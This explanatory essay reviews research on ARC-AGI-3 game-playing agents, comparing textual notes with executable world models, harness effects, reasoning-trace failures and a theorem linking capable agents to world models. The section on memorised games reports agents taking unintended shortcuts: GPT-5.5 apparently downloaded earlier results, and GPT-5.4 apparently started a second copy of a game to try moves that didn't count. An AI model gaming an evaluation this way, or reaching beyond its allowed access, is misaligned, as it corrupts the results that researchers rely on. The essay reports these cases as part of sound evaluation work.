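This measure is harsh for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A score near 100% means playing as efficiently as the typical successful player on every level, which few people do.

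Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize presents these as an easier demonstration set and keeps the rest for testing. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another set fully private. Almost all comparisons between agents with and without explicit theories use the 25 public games.

### A program or a page of notes?

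*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests an agent that runs on Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a language model read, edit and run files. The agent maintains a Python program that predicts the next screen, checks it against all the screens recorded so far, regularly simplifies it, and uses it to plan. The agent gets one attempt at each game and starts with an empty workspace. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.29%.

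These results, from May 2026, couldn't show which part of the design mattered. In a second study that summer, Rodionov built four versions of a simpler agent, each with one more requirement than the last:

- The textual agent keeps a description of the game's rules in a text file. It may run short pieces of Python, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator.
- The executable agent must also maintain a program of the game and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
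- The simplifying agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verifying agent also receives templates for its program and tools that replay every attempt and compare each predicted screen with the recorded one, cell by cell.

The table shows their average scores on the public games. The last column gives the ratio of the verifying agent's token cost to the textual agent's, with tokens weighted by price.

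| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplifying | Verifying | Relative cost of verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | not tested | not tested | 98.97 | 2.8 |
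| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | not tested | not tested | 98.77 | 3.4 |

Requiring the agent to write a program did not help by itself. The executable agent outperformed the textual one in only one of four settings, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort it did almost eight points worse. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator distracted the agent from playing the game. Simplification helped in three settings but hurt in the fourth, which used the weakest model and lowest effort, perhaps because it came too early.

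The verifying agent scored highest in every case, but its lead over the textual agent ranged from 2 to 13 points. A better model made more difference. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

All four agents have theories in some sense. The textual agent writes down the rules of the game and can use Python to work out a particular move. It lacks only a complete program that it can save and run. The experiment compares two ways of writing a theory, so it doesn't show how well a strong model would do if it wrote nothing down. The verifying agent also received templates and tools that the others lacked, so its lead may not come from the replay tests alone.

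Rodionov ran each version only once per game in each setting, so small differences are unreliable. In one game, the verifying agent with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.76 and left five levels unsolved, although it scored between 48 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. If it had scored 90, its average over the 25 games would have been 3.4 points higher, a larger difference than its lead over the textual agent in that setting. The pattern across settings is more reliable, because the verifying agent beat the textual one in all six comparisons. If the two were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 64.

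With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both agents completed all 183 public levels, which left little room for their scores to differ. The verifying agent used 7,758 actions, 23% fewer than the textual agent's 10,111. The human baselines add up to 17,135. Verification might be worth the extra computing when actions are slow or risky, as with a robot, but the notes are enough for a game where actions are quick and safe.

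### Why the same model scores 0.5% and 59%

Courtis and colleagues report much larger gains from explicit theories. OPINE-World raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.5% to 84.3% on the same public games, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.5% to 78.4%, both at high effort. Each run could use up to 2,000 actions per game and ended early if the agent spent more than 500 on one level. The agents had no access to the games' source code or the internet. The low baseline scores may exaggerate how much a strong language model needs a theory, since Rodionov's textual agent scored 58.85% with the same model, effort and games.

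The explanation lies in the baseline. The 0.5% figure is close to what GPT-5.5 scores in ARC Prize's test software, or harness, which gives the model no tools. According to OpenAI, this harness also discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, which would hurt a person's play too. The model therefore had to interpret the game again on each turn with only a record of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

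OpenAI changed these two things for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries. Together with Rodionov's results, this gives four scores for one model at maximum effort on the public games:

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, with recent moves and short notes | 13.3% |
| The same games, with its reasoning and summaries of earlier play | 38.3% |
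| Codex, with files, Python and written rules | 96.0% |
| Codex, with a verified program as well | 98.8% |

The step from 38.3% to 96.0% changes several things at once, including the prompts, so it doesn't isolate the value of code or of written rules. But most of the improvement comes before an executable theory is required.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its method, saying it uses a standard setup without any company's special settings to compare models fairly. That setup is reasonable for ranking models but is a poor baseline for judging what a theory adds, because it removes the model's memory along with the theory.

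OPINE-World's real advantage is therefore over other agents with memory and tools. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it scored 84.3%, about 25 points more than Rodionov's textual agent and 19 more than his verifying agent. Courtis and colleagues list his May agent at 63.7%, about six points above the figure he published. They also list DreamTeam, which divides exploring, modelling, testing and planning among specialised agents, at 38.1%. It completed six games, while OPINE-World completed 21. Twin, another recent system, builds a "digital twin" of the game during play but, according to Courtis and colleagues, lacks a formal method for choosing informative experiments.

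Much of OPINE-World's lead seems to come from how it chooses experiments. When Courtis and colleagues removed the priorities that direct it to untested effects, its score with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%. Like EMPA without its contact goals, this version could still write a theory but gathered too little evidence.

OPINE-World also benefits from keeping notes in English alongside its code. On five games, Courtis and colleagues compared it with a version that kept no written notes between revisions of the program. The full system scored higher and used fewer actions and tokens per completed level. The version without notes often failed when an effect had occurred only a few times and had several possible explanations. A deterministic program can encode only one explanation, while notes can list all of them, along with the evidence and the explanations that have already failed.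 The notes recover part of what EMPA represented in its posterior, though without probabilities.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, an agent that writes each game as a program, tests the program on its records and plans with it. It scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than Rodionov's textual agent with the same model. Another version, with Claude models, reached 98.98%. For both scores, the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This favours the agent, and part of the gain from rerunning would be luck, since a repeat can only raise the score.

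An agent can also keep the evidence itself instead of a theory. The PRO-LONG harness logs everything the agent has seen and done, and the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents that uses the same idea, PRO-LONG achieved similar scores to Schema and another specialised system with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

### Wrong theories in the reasoning traces

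A model still forms a theory when it isn't required to. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the traces with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a usable rule. In one game, the player has to rotate a container and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the rotation by step four and the paint by step six, but never combined them into a plan.

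The models also mistook new mechanics for those of games they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout, and used up actions testing those games' rules. A strong prior led them away from the evidence, just as familiar words misled the programs in the altered version of Baba Is You.

Winning a level could reinforce a false belief. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. This false rule was good enough for the first level, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept building on its mistake until the run failed.

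GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. It generated more explanations, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This evidence is less direct because it comes from a separate run. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize also ran it in a mode that asked for explanations.

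An executable theory might help with some of these failures. A program that treats the game as Breakout would soon predict a wrong screen, and the mismatch would be hard to overlook. But a program can't help an agent that never combines two correct observations, and replay verification might not catch the teleporting rule if that rule reproduced everything on the first level. Rodionov notes that the analysis identifies failures a testable model is meant to address, but doesn't compare agents with and without one.

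### Memorised games and unintended help

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the 25 public games, so their training data may include discussions or solutions of these games. A model that has memorised the rules doesn't need to infer them, which would weaken any comparison between theory-writing agents and others. Rodionov removed the games' names and every reference to the benchmark from the agent's files, but a model might still recognise a game from how it looks.

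Coding agents can also find help that the researcher didn't intend. In one of Rodionov's early experiments, GPT-5.5 appears to have recovered a game's real name and downloaded a record of earlier results. In an older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. A second copy is a perfect world model, so an agent that has one has no reason to build a theory. Agents with fewer instructions were more likely to take such shortcuts, which could have biased the ablation in favor of the textual agent. Rodionov blocked these shortcuts and discarded the affected results before running the ablation.

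Memorisation is less of a concern with the private games, but Rodionov had no access to them, so he couldn't repeat his ablation there. The available private results compare whole models under two harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the newer Provider Adapter harness, the model provider's own software preserves the model's reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations.

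| Model | Standard harness | Highest verified score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). For the later models, the Standard scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and the highest scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 99.09%.

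These scores rule out memorisation of the public games as the main reason for the strongest models' success. They also show that a model can play nearly perfectly without being required to write a simulator. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### What GPT-6 Astra writes down

GPT-6 Astra writes a kind of theory. ARC Prize found that, in the Standard harness, the model takes notes in a compact notation that it invents for each game. In a game with adjustable arms, one plan reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes record objects, coordinates, rules and the position of each control. The notes are explicit and structured, but no computer can run them, so the model has to work out their consequences itself. GPT-o1 often got this task wrong in Baba Is You, and TheoryCoder left it to a program.

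The notes are also incomplete. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with only its notes and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning and the conversation. It either left things it later needed out of its notes or lost time working them out again. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% in the Standard one. Keeping the conversation may therefore matter as much as keeping long chains of reasoning. Outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't tell whether it contains something like a list of rules.

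When ARC Prize gave the same model a place to run code, in the PRO-LONG harness, the model built executable theories without being required to. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Strong models may therefore still use explicit theories, but decide for themselves when to write one.

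Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but he said that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is and that he expects trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. The games mostly lack the random events, hidden causes and continuous motion that make theories hard to write. A longer task might also involve more than a model can keep track of in its notes.

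Smaller models depend more on the software around them. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which entrants' agents play hidden games offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. For comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the stronger open-weight models on ARC Prize's list, scored 5.81% in October. The models differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

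The competition doesn't favour heavily prescribed theories, however. Tufa Labs' entry in June, which led the field at that stage, had a small model write and run Python as it played. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-built tools made the agent worse and letting the model improvise worked better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files so it can continue when its context runs out. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, and doesn't measure how much the files contribute.

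### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. In that sense, the agent must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

The proof uses pairs of goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with some probability $p$, and the agent will pull it ten times. An observer lets the agent choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If $p = 0.7$, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7. The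 observer sees the choice change at 7 and can estimate $p$ as 7/10 from these choices alone.

With $n$ pulls, an agent that always chooses the likelier goal reveals $p$ to within $1/n$. An agent that sometimes fails gives a rougher estimate, which still improves as the goals get longer. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the rules stay fixed and that every state can be reached from every other. It doesn't apply to an agent that optimizes only for the next step, since that agent can act well without being able to predict later steps.

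This result is compatible with every agent in the debate, because the recoverable model could be a Python program, a page of notes, or an unreadable pattern spread across billions of numerical weights. EMPA's designers wanted laws that hold for a whole class of objects and that the learner can change one at a time, but the theorem requires neither property. The observer recovers separate probabilities for particular states and actions, which are more like the table of states than the rule "red kills".

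The theorem also applies only to agents with broad abilities. ARC-AGI-3 sets one goal per level, and an agent can reach it without learning anything that doesn't affect the route. Opus, for example, won a level despite having a false rule about clicking. A closer test would set many goals, like the unusual ones Lake and colleagues proposed for Frostbite. An agent that could switch among all of them would have to know how the whole game works. Even then, the theorem wouldn't show how the agent learned this, or whether learning took 300 actions or 300 million.
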